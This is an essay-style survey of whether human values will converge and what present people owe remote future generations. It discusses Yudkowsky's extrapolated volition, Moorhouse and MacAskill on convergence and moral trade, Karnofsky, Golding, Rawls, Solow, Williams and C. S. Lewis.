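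Even if Parfit is right, later people might agree with one another but not with us. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suspect that if there is a correct moral view, most people would find it weird or even alien. People might then avoid acting on it. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without having some motive to avoid it. If they are right, a man who loves eggs has a reason not to find out how hens live. Others think someone can hold such a belief without the motive, in which case he might learn that eating eggs is wrong and go on eating them. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people already do both with charity. Some dislike being lectured about how much they should give, while others accept that they should give more but don't.

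### What we would want if we knew more

People who don't believe in moral truths of this kind can still hope that values will converge, at least among humans. Nearly all humans feel pain, become attached to others and resent being cheated. Most also accept that they should correct false beliefs and remove contradictions from their views. People who start with similar minds and reason in similar ways might end up with similar values, even though an intelligent alien would not.

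The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to know what goal to give a superintelligent AI, so he tried to define the values humans would reach on reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argues that the AI should act on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would consider what he would ask for if he knew this.

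Becoming more like the person one wishes to be requires a larger change. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve. But he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become less hateful. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred really wants.

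Yudkowsky names three ways the method can become unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred could develop in several directions and nobody can tell which. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He might accept at once that he wants box B, need years of education to accept another conclusion, and be unable to understand a third.

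The AI would then look for wishes on which people's extrapolated selves strongly agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people share it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a clear, strong one held by 10 percent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80 percent chance that our distant successors would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

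This defines convergence without showing that it would happen. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find. He accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and wanted the AI to shut down safely if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge as one of the proposal's main problems, and adds that Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

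His best argument for the method doesn't depend on convergence. He imagines Islamist terrorists who are clever enough to build such an AI and humble enough to fear that they have misunderstood Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist who was building one. They couldn't persuade him to obey the Qur'an, so they would ask him to consider what he would want if he were wiser, and to include everyone else in the calculation. The atheist would give them the same advice. People who disagree about almost everything might therefore accept the procedure if each side feared its own mistakes, though few fanatics do.

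Yudkowsky did not expect the result to look familiar, either. He thought an American of 1800 would be horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He was sure that something in a good future would horrify us too. So he considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and either allow or stop it. But a tolerant judge from 1800 might have prevented the America of 2000. Always deferring to the judge's horror would let people of the past veto moral progress, while always ignoring it would make the judge pointless.

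### Values that a short list leaves out

Yudkowsky proposed such an elaborate method partly because he thought nobody could write down what humans value. In his example, human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and programmers copy only ten of them into a powerful AI. The AI would ignore the rest, and might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom.

In a later essay, *Value Is Fragile* (2009), he argued that leaving out one human value could ruin a future shaped by all the others. His example was boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Nothing in that experience would be bad, but most people would see that future as an enormous waste.

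How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. Suppose a future has nine of ten equally important goods in full but lacks the tenth. If the goods add up, the future has lost a tenth of its value. If they multiply, so that knowledge or pleasure, for example, is worth nothing without variety, it has lost all its value. Small shortfalls also matter more when goods multiply. With all ten goods at 90 percent of their full level, the future has about 35 percent of the possible value.

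The claim is most convincing for a machine that pursues a short list of goals as far as it can, and less so for ordinary societies. Our great-grandparents ranked honour, chastity and obedience quite differently from most people in the West today, yet few of us think their lives were worthless. Our great-grandparents also had neighbours who could complain when someone took one value too far. If later people had great power and nobody to restrain them, a difference of that size might matter much more.

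### Why well-informed people might still disagree

Tomasik gave a reason to doubt convergence in his 2013 essay on spreading values. The world tends to correct false beliefs, but it doesn't similarly push people toward any particular value. A farmer who is wrong about how a disease spreads will lose hens until he changes his mind or goes out of business, but one whose beliefs are all accurate will lose nothing by being indifferent to suffering. Selection does favor some values, but not particularly those that people would endorse on reflection.

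A realist could reply that most mistakes in pure mathematics have no practical consequences either, and mathematicians still agree. But mathematicians share a standard for what counts as a proof, and moral philosophers have no such test. Two philosophers can fully understand the same argument and still disagree about whether to accept its conclusion or reject one of its premises.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the agreement we see today may be misleading. People with very different values all want to be healthy and reasonably rich, because health and money are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose one woman thinks a good life consists of pleasure, and her sister thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Today both would support a new hospital. If technology could give people any life they chose, the first might want everyone in a permanent state of bliss, while her sister would object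 that people in that state no longer wanted anything in particular.

Agreement can also come from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy for much of the nineteenth century. The American government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it, presumably sincerely, but their agreement with other Americans isn't good evidence that both groups would have reached the same view through reflection.

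People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so small differences between their values could still grow. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and almost three kilometres apart after a hundred miles. AI might let each person run billions of simulations of herself thinking for millions of years, which would remove many factual mistakes but also give small differences far more time to grow. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers toward one destination, which a moral realist would deny.

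For anti-realists, shared values are hard to reach because people would have to agree on so much. Even two people who both wanted to maximize pleasure would need to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant, including ones nobody has had, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect. Whenever an intuition conflicted with a simpler theory, one might give up the intuition and the other the theory, and neither facts nor consistency would settle which to give up.

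Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore find it less plausible that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. In their view, either something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, leads very different minds to the same view, or even humans will end up with different views. This seems too strong as a general claim about human values. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve at least half the value of the best future humanity could reach. Later people could agree far less closely than that and still agree that nobody should torture a mind for fun. A shared psychology might be enough for that agreement, and for agreement on much of what the egg campaigner cares about.

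Past moral progress offers less support for convergence than it seems to. Present-day Westerners see history as moving toward the right values, but they would probably think so whatever values it had produced, because they learned their values from the result. Someone with other values could judge the same history differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that if American women had always averaged at least four children, more than a billion people would now live in the United States. To a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being and so counts each extra happy life as a gain, the change to small families may have been an enormous loss. Someone concerned about animals could point to factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and was killing over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025.

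Finally, people may not want to follow the conclusions they would reach. Suppose a man is about to buy his wife a birthday present, and an AI tells him that after a million years of thought he would give the money to strangers instead. He may well believe the AI and still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting to do whatever turns out to be best from wanting particular things that one thinks are best. They suspect most people have only the second motive. Similarly, politicians choose advisers who can tell them how to carry out their programme, and rarely ask whether the programme is a mistake.

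Great wealth may not make people much more generous, even though people who already have everything they want for themselves lose little by giving the rest away. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6 percent of the income, all of which they could give away without becoming poorer.

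### Trade between people who never agree

People whose values don't converge could still bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if a future close to the best possible one is hard to reach, bargaining is the most likely way to reach it. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both will think the world has improved, though neither has changed their values.

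A small group could achieve a lot in this way if what it wants costs others little. Imagine 100 computer owners who each earn 100 units a year. Five of them care whether digital minds suffer. The other 95 don't, but would each lose one unit by running digital minds without pain. The five could pay each of the others two units, using 190 of the 500 units the five earn in total. The 95 would then be better off and no mind would suffer, whereas under majority rule the 95 would outvote the five.

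Trade works best between people who want different things. Those who want a comfortable human society could take the Milky Way, and those who want as much happiness as possible could take the other galaxies within reach. People can also produce something that satisfies two views at once, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Trade is much harder when each side wants all the resources used in its own way. For example, two people who each want the universe filled with worship of a different god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

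*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a similar divide over what should come after present-day humanity. Some people think a great future must be recognisably human in its values, and that one run by AI successors might seem empty however much moral reflection it contained. Others think it must be radically different from today, in its values and perhaps in who lives there. Dividing space between the two groups might satisfy both, unless the first group objects to the second group's future existing at all.

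Threats could spoil these bargains. An owner who had never planned to run minds in pain might threaten to do so unless the five paid him. If they pay, other owners will copy him, and if they refuse, he may carry out the threat to show he is serious. The more the five care about suffering, the more he can demand. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a small amount of suffering from such threats could cancel much of the value of a good future, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness. They admit they haven't studied threats in depth, and say little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage people to make them.

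Trade also requires someone who holds the better values and owns something to offer. If one dictator controls everything, a minority that cares about digital minds has nothing to offer him. Timing matters too, because people who still want houses and medicine might happily give up distant galaxies in exchange, but once they are very rich, they may want only more galaxies.

In his 2022 book, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1 percent of the value of the best possible future. He has since raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent because of the arguments about convergence and trade. These are personal judgments, and even a future with 5 percent of the best possible value could be far better than the present.

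### Principles that later people will not condemn

Someone who doubts that everyone's values will converge might still want to avoid moral mistakes that she would regret if she learned more. In *Future-Proof Ethics*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) observes that people who relied on common sense and the customs of their time have accepted slavery, wife-beating and the hanging of gay men. To avoid similar mistakes, he looks for principles that would have guided those people better and might guide us better too.

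Karnofsky's candidate has three parts. The first is to derive moral judgments from a few well-examined principles instead of judging each case by intuition, as a physicist uses the law of gravitation instead of guessing how each object will fall. The second is "thin utilitarianism", which requires consistent weights for comparing any two benefits, so that saving a child from drowning is worth some definite number of children's educations. It also implies that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. He bases this part on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which he thinks shows that anyone who wants ethics to depend on other people's needs and wishes has strong reason to accept such weights. The third part is sentientism, the view that any being that can feel pleasure or suffer counts morally, including a farm animal or a digital mind.

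A common objection is that later values will be different without being better, and that we see past changes in values as progress only because we judge them by our own standards. One commenter on *Future-Proof Ethics* imagined a man from 1400 who sees our sexual customs and resolves not to become like us. Karnofsky replies in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that he counts a change as progress only if the reader would count it too, for instance because it came from better knowledge or reasoning. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what a better-informed version of himself would think of his choices.

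This weaker aim answers the objection, because a person can try to satisfy her own wiser self without assuming that anyone else's wiser self would agree. But she has no guarantee that later generations won't condemn her. The man from 1400 could follow Karnofsky's advice sincerely, and his wiser self might still be a devout Christian who disapproved of us.

Karnofsky's main historical evidence comes from Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the founder of utilitarianism. Bentham called for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery, an end to physical punishment of children and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. He also argued that the law should protect animals because they can suffer. Most of these opinions were rare in his time and are common in the West today.

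Bentham had other ideas that aged badly. He proposed that a private company run a national chain of workhouses, with the power to detain beggars and make them work. John Stuart Mill, his most famous follower, defended women's rights but also thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern peoples he considered barbarians, and he worked for the East India Company for over thirty years. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom another commenter on *Future-Proof Ethics* mentions, was also a utilitarian, but he attacked Mill's defence of liberty and of women's rights. Since the two men reached opposite conclusions from the same principle, the principle can't fully explain why Mill reached his.

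The eugenicists are a harder case, because they believed they were ahead of their time. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers in Britain and the United States wanted to stop people they considered unfit from having children, and appealed to science and the welfare of future generations. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and American states later sterilised more than 60,000 people. Most people now see this as a grave wrong.

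Sentientism would have required the reformers to count the suffering of the people they sterilised. But they thought the benefits to later generations would be enormous, and thin utilitarianism allows large enough benefits to outweigh any harm. A better understanding of genetics would have corrected some of their mistakes, but a firm rule against operating on people without their consent would have stopped them sooner. Karnofsky keeps some such rules, such as not deceiving people, and applies utilitarianism only where it doesn't conflict with them. That seems wise, but it means he doesn't rely on his three principles alone to avoid later condemnation.

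Any list of reformers who were ahead of their time is biased, because people remember successful proposals more often than failed ones. Suppose reformers in 1800 made 1,000 unpopular proposals, and later generations accepted 100 of them. If we still remember 80 of the 100 successes but only 20 of the 900 failures, then 80 percent of the proposals we remember succeeded, although the true rate was 10 percent. The commenter who mentioned Stephen wondered whether famous utilitarians are famous partly because their ideas won. It would be fairer to collect everything a group of reformers proposed in some past year and count how much of it later people accepted. Karnofsky treats the record as only suggestive, and allows that it may show more about the kind of person who becomes a utilitarian than about the theory.

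Whether a past thinker seems vindicated also depends on when one judges. Bentham asked whether animals can suffer, but in the same passage he said that people may kill and eat them, because animals are none the worse for being dead. Most people today agree with him on both points, so he seems vindicated. If the egg campaigner's successors win, he may seem right about suffering but wrong about killing.

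### Expecting others to come round

To predict what our descendants or our wiser selves will believe, we have to rely partly on our own sense of where opinion is going. Psychologists have found two reasons to distrust that sense.

The first is the end of history illusion that Buhler mentioned. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected them to change in the next ten. They compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. If people predicted well, 30-year-olds would on average expect about as much change as 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people expected less change than the older group remembered. In another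 experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band they had liked best ten years earlier.

Some of the gap between how much people remember changing and how much they expect to change may not be a mistake. Someone who expects her interest in tradition to change, but doesn't know in which direction, might reasonably give its present level as her best guess. People may also exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked this for personality against a survey that had tested the same Americans about ten years apart, and the actual changes were closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted. The researchers had no similar check for values.

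The other bias is that people tend to expect public opinion to move toward their own views. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans for their opinions on nine subjects, from abortion to soft drinks, and how popular they thought each opinion would be in one to twenty years. Among those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91 percent thought that more Americans would want this in twenty years, compared with 47 percent of those who wanted it to be harder to get. The researchers found the same tendency on all nine subjects.

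People expected others to move toward their views whether or not they thought most already agreed. In a second study, 602 people estimated how many of the other participants supported Donald Trump. His supporters estimated 49 percent and expected 57 percent a year later, while his opponents estimated 37 percent and expected 29 percent. Participants showed the same bias when they could earn money by predicting accurately. The researchers also surveyed 824 people in China, Japan, Britain and the Netherlands about left-wing and right-wing politics, and found the bias everywhere except the Netherlands, where the evidence was unclear.

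In a fourth study, Rogers and colleagues asked 277 people whether they preferred Apple or Android phones. Some then wrote down why a sensible person might share their preference, and others why a sensible person might prefer the rival system. Those in the first group came to see the choice as more a matter of fact, and 85 percent of them expected their favourite to be the more popular in five years, compared with 70 percent of the second group. Moral realists, who believe in moral truths, may therefore be especially likely to expect everyone to come to share their views, whether or not those views are correct.

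Believing that one's side is winning may also make people do less. In 2014 the researchers worked with the Democratic Governors Association to send fundraising emails to 660,542 addresses. Half the emails cited a poll showing the Democratic candidate in Florida ahead, and half cited one showing him behind. In the first group 145 people donated, compared with 196 in the second. The difference is clear, but the election was only a few months away, and people may respond differently to predictions about the far future.

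Neither set of studies measured expectations beyond twenty years or followed a moral belief through several generations. Quoidbach and colleagues compared people with their own earlier or later selves, whereas change over centuries happens largely because new generations replace older ones. Their results don't show how much values will change by the year 3000, or in which direction. But the studies do give the egg campaigner a reason to distrust her feeling that everyone will eventually oppose cages. An egg farmer may feel equally sure that people will one day see the campaign as a foolish fad, and he has the same reason to distrust that feeling.

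## What we owe to people whose values we do not know

When we want to help a stranger, we usually start by asking what they want. We cannot ask people who will live a thousand years from now, and people on either side of the dispute over egg farming have little reason to trust their feelings about what those future people will believe. So it is unclear how much either side could owe them, or what it could do for them.

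According to the historian Katrina Forrester, political philosophers in the 1960s wrote mostly about the present. When they began to consider the future, they wrote mostly about the near future, and they turned to the remote future only as they confronted environmental problems in the 1970s. Martin Golding, writing near the start of this change, doubted that we owe much to people in the remote future, because they may not share our idea of a good life.

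### Golding's argument

Golding's "Obligations to Future Generations" (1972) is about people with whom we cannot expect to share a common life, which excludes our children and grandchildren. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If we have an obligation to remote people, they must have a claim on us.
2. Someone's claim obliges us only if he belongs to our moral community.
3. People belong to one moral community because they have made an agreement, because they benefit from one another's efforts, or because some of them care about the good of the others as if it were their own.
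4. Remote people can't make agreements with us or do anything for us, so they can belong only if we care about their good in this way.
5. We can do that only if their idea of a good life, which Golding calls a "social ideal", is close enough to ours.
6. We don't know whether it will be, and the further ahead they live, the less likely it is.
7. So it is doubtful that we have obligations to remote people, and more doubtful the more remote they are.

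*A Preliminary Report on the Idea of Justice between Generations* (Huang, 1997) quotes Golding's tentative view that later people have "presumptive rights". But Golding suggested that if we have a duty to very distant generations, it may be a duty not to plan for them. He imagined a "Programmed Man" who always keeps a finger on a button that stimulates the pleasure centres of his brain, and doubted that we would have to promote that man's idea of a good life.

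In *Justice and Future Generations*, the philosopher Clayton Hubin complained that Golding's account leads to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism", though he did not pursue the point. A present-day case shows the problem. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Andamans, have refused almost all contact with outsiders. They have no agreement with a shipping company in Rotterdam and do nothing for it, and nobody at the company knows what they think a good life is. Golding's premises make it doubtful that the company has obligations to them, yet it would plainly wrong them by dumping nuclear waste on their beach.

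Golding could answer that the islanders are human and must want their children to be healthy, so the company knows enough about their ideal. But if remote people are human too, we know as much about their ideal.

His doubts are more reasonable when outsiders want to do good. In 1974 a film crew and some anthropologists left presents on the island's beach. The islanders took the coconuts and aluminium cookware but speared a live pig and a doll and buried them. The visitors needed to know much more about the islanders to choose a good present than to avoid poisoning them. So if we don't know what people value, we have reason to be modest about choosing presents for them, but only a poor excuse for harming them.

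The political theorist Avner de-Shalit tried to extend the idea of a moral community through time. In *Future generations, obligations to* (De-Shalit 1998), he calls this perhaps the most plausible approach. According to *Future Generations* (Partridge 2001), de-Shalit thinks people who never meet can belong to one community if they take part in the same culture and have similar enough moral views to argue with one another. For example, the men who wrote the US Constitution said it was for their posterity, and judges are still bound by it. De-Shalit accepts that this shared background will change, and that it will eventually become questionable whether remote people belong to the same community.

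If we had duties only to people who share our values, a generation that changed its successors' values more would owe them less. *Obligations to future generations*, Lancaster University's notes for a course on environmental decisions, gives a simpler objection. Even if our culture ends and the people who come later have no connection with it, it would still be wrong to leave them nuclear and industrial waste that we know will hurt them. A shared culture may give us additional duties, but we have some duties without it.

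### Tastes and needs

In "Justice between Generations" (1977), Brian Barry admitted that we do not know the tastes of our remote descendants, but he thought they were unlikely to want skin cancer, eroded soil or the flooding of all low-lying land. Huang reports that Barry was particularly worried about what he called the "ecological sleeper-effect", in which something we do now causes no trouble for hundreds of years and then causes a catastrophe. We can know that such a catastrophe would be bad for its victims without knowing their religion or politics.

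Gregory Kavka gave a similar reply in "The Futurity Problem" (1978). He argued that later people will need food, air, room to move and energy before they can satisfy most of their other desires, whatever those are. So Golding is right that we cannot know everything remote people will want, but we can know some things they will need to get it. Kavka also compared remote people with living strangers. We often know little about the tastes of people in a distant country, but we don't conclude that we may ignore a famine there.

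*What Do We Owe Posterity?* (Partridge, 1981) argues that our descendants will need farmland, water and protection from radiation "whatever their tastes in music and poetry". *Posterity and the "Strains of Commitment"* (Partridge, 1995) adds that we should put preventing misery ahead of promoting happiness. Later people's pains will have much the same causes as ours, because they will have similar bodies and depend on the same planet, but their pleasures will come from culture and technology that we can't imagine.

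Not knowing what technology future people will have may be a more serious problem than not knowing their tastes. If people in 2500 can cure skin cancer with a pill, damage to the ozone layer will hurt them less. The political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli argues that our responsibility to later people is limited because we don't know how fast or in what direction science will develop. That is reasonable up to a point, but the cure may never arrive. If a leak would kill 1,000 people without a cure, and there is an even chance that they will have one, the expected number of deaths is still 500.

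Another reply doesn't require us to know anything about people in the far future. In *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation* (1992), the economist Richard Howarth argues that we must provide for today's children, who will have to provide for theirs, and so on. If we ruin the conditions that later generations need, we wrong children who are alive now, because they will be unable to do their duty to their own children and still live well. Each generation has to know only the next one. But each will also decide what its children need, and if every generation changes that judgment slightly, distant generations may receive something that nobody today would consider a benefit.

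### Means that serve many purposes

Barry and Kavka showed that we know enough to avoid some harms to future people. We could also leave them things that are useful whatever they value, which Rawls called primary goods. These include liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that let people respect themselves. A missionary and a mountaineer want very different lives, but both need freedom to travel and money for the journey.

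Rawls imagined people agreeing on rules for their society without knowing their own place in it or what they value. They can still prefer more primary goods to fewer. To address relations between generations, he also assumed that they do not know which generation they belong to. According to Partridge, Rawls thought they would agree that each generation should preserve the gains of culture and civilisation, maintain just institutions, and set aside a suitable amount of capital, including both knowledge and machines.

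In the first version of this argument, Rawls assumed that everyone making the agreement was alive at the same time, so they had no selfish reason to save for later generations. To fix this, he assumed that each of them cared about someone in the next generation, which Lancaster University describes as ad hoc. He later asked what rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. That gives them a reason to save, since they would want earlier generations to have saved for them.

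The economist Robert Solow reached a similar position without an imaginary agreement. In a 1991 lecture, "Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective", he stressed how little we know about later generations' tastes and technology. He concluded that we don't owe them any particular thing, but should leave them the capacity to be as well off as we are. We may burn oil, for example, if we leave something else that will do the same job. Partridge points out that saving the oil itself would be pointless, because sharing it equally with everyone far into the future would give each person about a cupful.

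Another economist, John Hartwick, proposed a rule for how a country could do this. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $80 and costs $30 to extract. The remaining $50 comes from using up something that later people could have used, so the country should invest it, perhaps in schools or solar power, and spend only what the investments earn. The rule works only if other kinds of capital can replace what is lost. Solow did not think they could replace everything, and accepted that people might preserve a place like Yosemite for its own sake.

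Money and liberty are also more useful for some purposes than for others. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods suit people with individual plans better than people whose idea of a good life requires a particular kind of society. A woman who wants to live among neighbours who all worship together can't buy this with a larger income, and her neighbours may use their liberty not to join in. Leaving primary goods to later people therefore favours some of the values they might hold over others.

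Sometimes people want to pass on their values too. Lancaster University recounts an example from the environmental philosopher Bryan Norton, in which one generation saves a rare wetland and the next, which has no interest in nature, drains it to build a drive-in McDonald's. The first generation left its successors a choice, as Solow recommends, but the conservationists would not think they had succeeded. To succeed by their own standard, they would also have had to teach their children to love wetlands.

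### Beings without human bodies

Partridge states that his reply assumes later people will be biological humans. A digital mind cannot get skin cancer and doesn't need to breathe, and a flood would matter to it only if the water reached its computers. If most later minds are digital, Barry's list gives little guidance about them.

Kavka's argument holds up better because he treats needs as things people must have before they can get whatever else they want. A digital mind would need energy, working hardware and protection from anyone who could alter or delete it. But we can't complete the list without knowing how people will build such minds. We have a long and detailed record of what has hurt humans to start from, but with a new kind of mind, we might not know whether being switched off for a year did it serious harm or none.

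General means seem a safer choice, because almost any goal requires energy and security. But Rawls's list of primary goods includes some that only certain minds could use. Freedom of conscience is valuable to someone who might change her religion, but useless to a mind that cannot revise its goals. A mind that wants only fourteen stars to exist would have even less use for anything we could leave it.

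Solow's proposal that later people should be able to live as well as we do requires some way to compare their well-being with ours. If well-being means getting what one wants, a generation could use up nearly all resources and still fulfil its duty by designing successors who want very little. To call that unfair, we have to judge which lives are better, and primary goods and capacities were supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

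Later people could also use the resources we leave them for cruel purposes. If we leave a large supply of energy to a society whose rulers run minds in pain because it is cheaper, the rulers can run more of those minds. Solow's rule treats later people as a single heir who will use the inheritance for its own benefit, but some later people may have complete power over others. For the minds in pain, the rulers' values matter more than how much we leave.

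The human cases have this weakness too, since an heir who owned slaves could have used his inheritance to buy more. So although Rawls lists leaving capital and leaving just institutions together, they affect the powerless very differently. An institution that protects any mind able to suffer would help the powerless without assuming they have human bodies. It would not be neutral between values, because it would stop the rulers from doing what they want.

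### The relativism of distance

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to hesitate before judging people whose way of life is very remote from ours. He called an outlook a "real option" for a group if its members already live by it or could come to do so in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Buddhism is a real option for many people in Ohio, but the life of a medieval samurai isn't, because someone there has no lord to serve and would only be playing a part.

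In "The Truth in Relativism" (1975) and *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that our disagreement with the samurai is "notional". We can see that his outlook conflicts with ours, but there is little point in asking which is right, because nobody has to choose between them. Williams called this the relativism of distance. It does not apply to a neighbour whose outlook we could adopt. Williams also thought we might still be able to call a past society unjust, even if we could not usefully appraise its whole outlook.

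A digital society whose rulers ignored suffering would be at least as distant from us as the samurai. If distance alone took away our standing to criticise a society, we would have no standing to criticise this one. But our opinion of the samurai cannot change how they lived, whereas we may help to create the digital society, and our opinion of it may affect whether it ever exists. An engineer who chooses motives for a new mind has a real decision to make, even if she could never live as that mind will.

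Whether an outlook is a real option can also change over time. Each generation might be able to adopt the next one's outlook, even though the first could never have adopted the tenth's. So people in the first generation who are considering a small change have reason to ask where a series of such changes could lead.

In the 1985 book, Williams treated the future as a special case. He thought we should not try to fix particular values in a later society, but could try to pass on free inquiry and the habit of reflecting on how one lives. He recognised that passing these on is not neutral either, because some ways of life could not survive them. The relativism of distance is a good reason not to blame people in the year 5000 for living in ways we don't understand, but a much weaker reason to be indifferent about what sort of people they will be.

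### Whose standard counts

If we care which future comes about, we need a standard for comparing the possibilities. We might use our own values or those of the people who will live in each future.

One view is that we can judge the future only by our own values. Anyone making a judgment has to use values she accepts, and if she gives weight to what later people want, she does so because she thinks their wishes matter. On this view, a future that its inhabitants love could still be terrible, for example if they all enjoyed torturing animals.

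Hanson has argued against trying to control later people's values. He asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not control ours. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that this is a bad test, because nearly everyone is glad to have ended up with their own values rather than others. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we had not interfered.

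Carlsmith suggests asking whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they had not made us more like them. One traditional answer is that they would. If someone could have explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he would have been pleased that later people abolished it, and preventing them would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson thinks most changes in values did not come from better reasoning, so the Greeks might still be horrified on reflection. In that case, it is hard to see why anyone who cares about the future should treat the Greeks' failure to control us as a model. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about control and thinks people should take that discomfort seriously.

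Another view is that later people have authority over their own lives. In *Introduction to the Problem*, the first chapter of his dissertation, Partridge holds that later generations should decide what makes them happy and that we should keep their options open. He quotes the philosopher John Passmore, who wrote in 1974 that we should do nothing to reduce the "freedom of thought and action" of people a century from now. If later people prefer to spend their lives alone in virtual worlds, some of us will find this bleak, but that hardly justifies stopping them.

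These views conflict less than they seem to. A mother who values her daughter's freedom to choose a career is acting on her own values when she accepts a choice she dislikes. Similarly, someone who judges the future by her own values can leave most decisions to the people who will live with them, because she values self-determination. She only has to reject the stronger claim that whatever later people approve of is good.

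Authority over one's own life does not include authority over other people's, so the rulers' approval cannot justify running minds in pain. Nor does authority over one's own life settle who should exist. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who values only paperclips. Someone diverts it to a different button and creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Bill's wishes count once he exists, but they could not have guided the choice to create him instead of her.

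People's wishes are also a poor guide when their expectations have been lowered. Barry (1997) argues in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice* that we owe later people the opportunity for a good life rather than whatever satisfies their preferences, because preferences adapt to a damaged environment. He imagines people conditioned to enjoy walking on artificial grass among plastic trees while electronic birds sing overhead. He thinks something horrible would have happened to them even if they never missed nature.

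This goes well beyond his remark about skin cancer, which relied on a safe guess about what later people would want, because here he overrules what they do want. Many people will share his reaction to the plastic trees, but some of their great-great-grandparents would have reacted the same way to children who had never worked on a farm. Barry's judgment is more convincing if someone deliberately conditioned people to prefer plastic in order to sell the forest. They would then have grounds to complain about how they came to prefer plastic, even if they did not want to complain.

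### C. S. Lewis's objection

C. S. Lewis thought the greatest danger lay in the power to condition people. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including later generations, with nature as the tool. Meyer (2008), in *Intergenerational Justice*, similarly observes that living people can influence later people's desires as well as their circumstances, while people in the remote future can do nothing to people alive today.

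Lewis imagined that planners in one age, perhaps the hundredth century, would break free of tradition and learn to make their descendants want whatever the planners chose. This would leave later generations weaker, however advanced their machines. The planners would not really be in control either. Having rejected every inherited standard, they would have no reason to prefer one design for humanity to another, and would follow whatever impulses nature had given them.

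Parents and teachers have always influenced children's values, so Lewis had to explain why the planners' influence was different. He compared traditional teaching to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the planners' kind to a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A traditional teacher accepts the standards he teaches and can be criticised for breaking them, whereas the planners are not bound by the values they instil.

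Lewis believed that the standards binding both teacher and pupil were objective, and he illustrated them with moral sayings from many civilisations. Cross-cultural studies give his list some support, though they do not show that the shared norms are true. His full argument depends on the standards being objective. Someone who thinks all values have human origins will not agree that the planners have left the only possible source of reasons, since the planners might still care sincerely about kindness.

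His complaint about domination doesn't depend on it, because the planners would still have complete power over people who could never answer back. Jürgen Habermas made a related objection to genetic design in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). A daughter can dispute and eventually reject what her parents taught her, but she can't argue with a decision they made about her genes. A campaigner who persuades people that hens matter leaves them able to change their minds. If she edited their brains instead, she might produce the same belief and make it impossible for them to question it.

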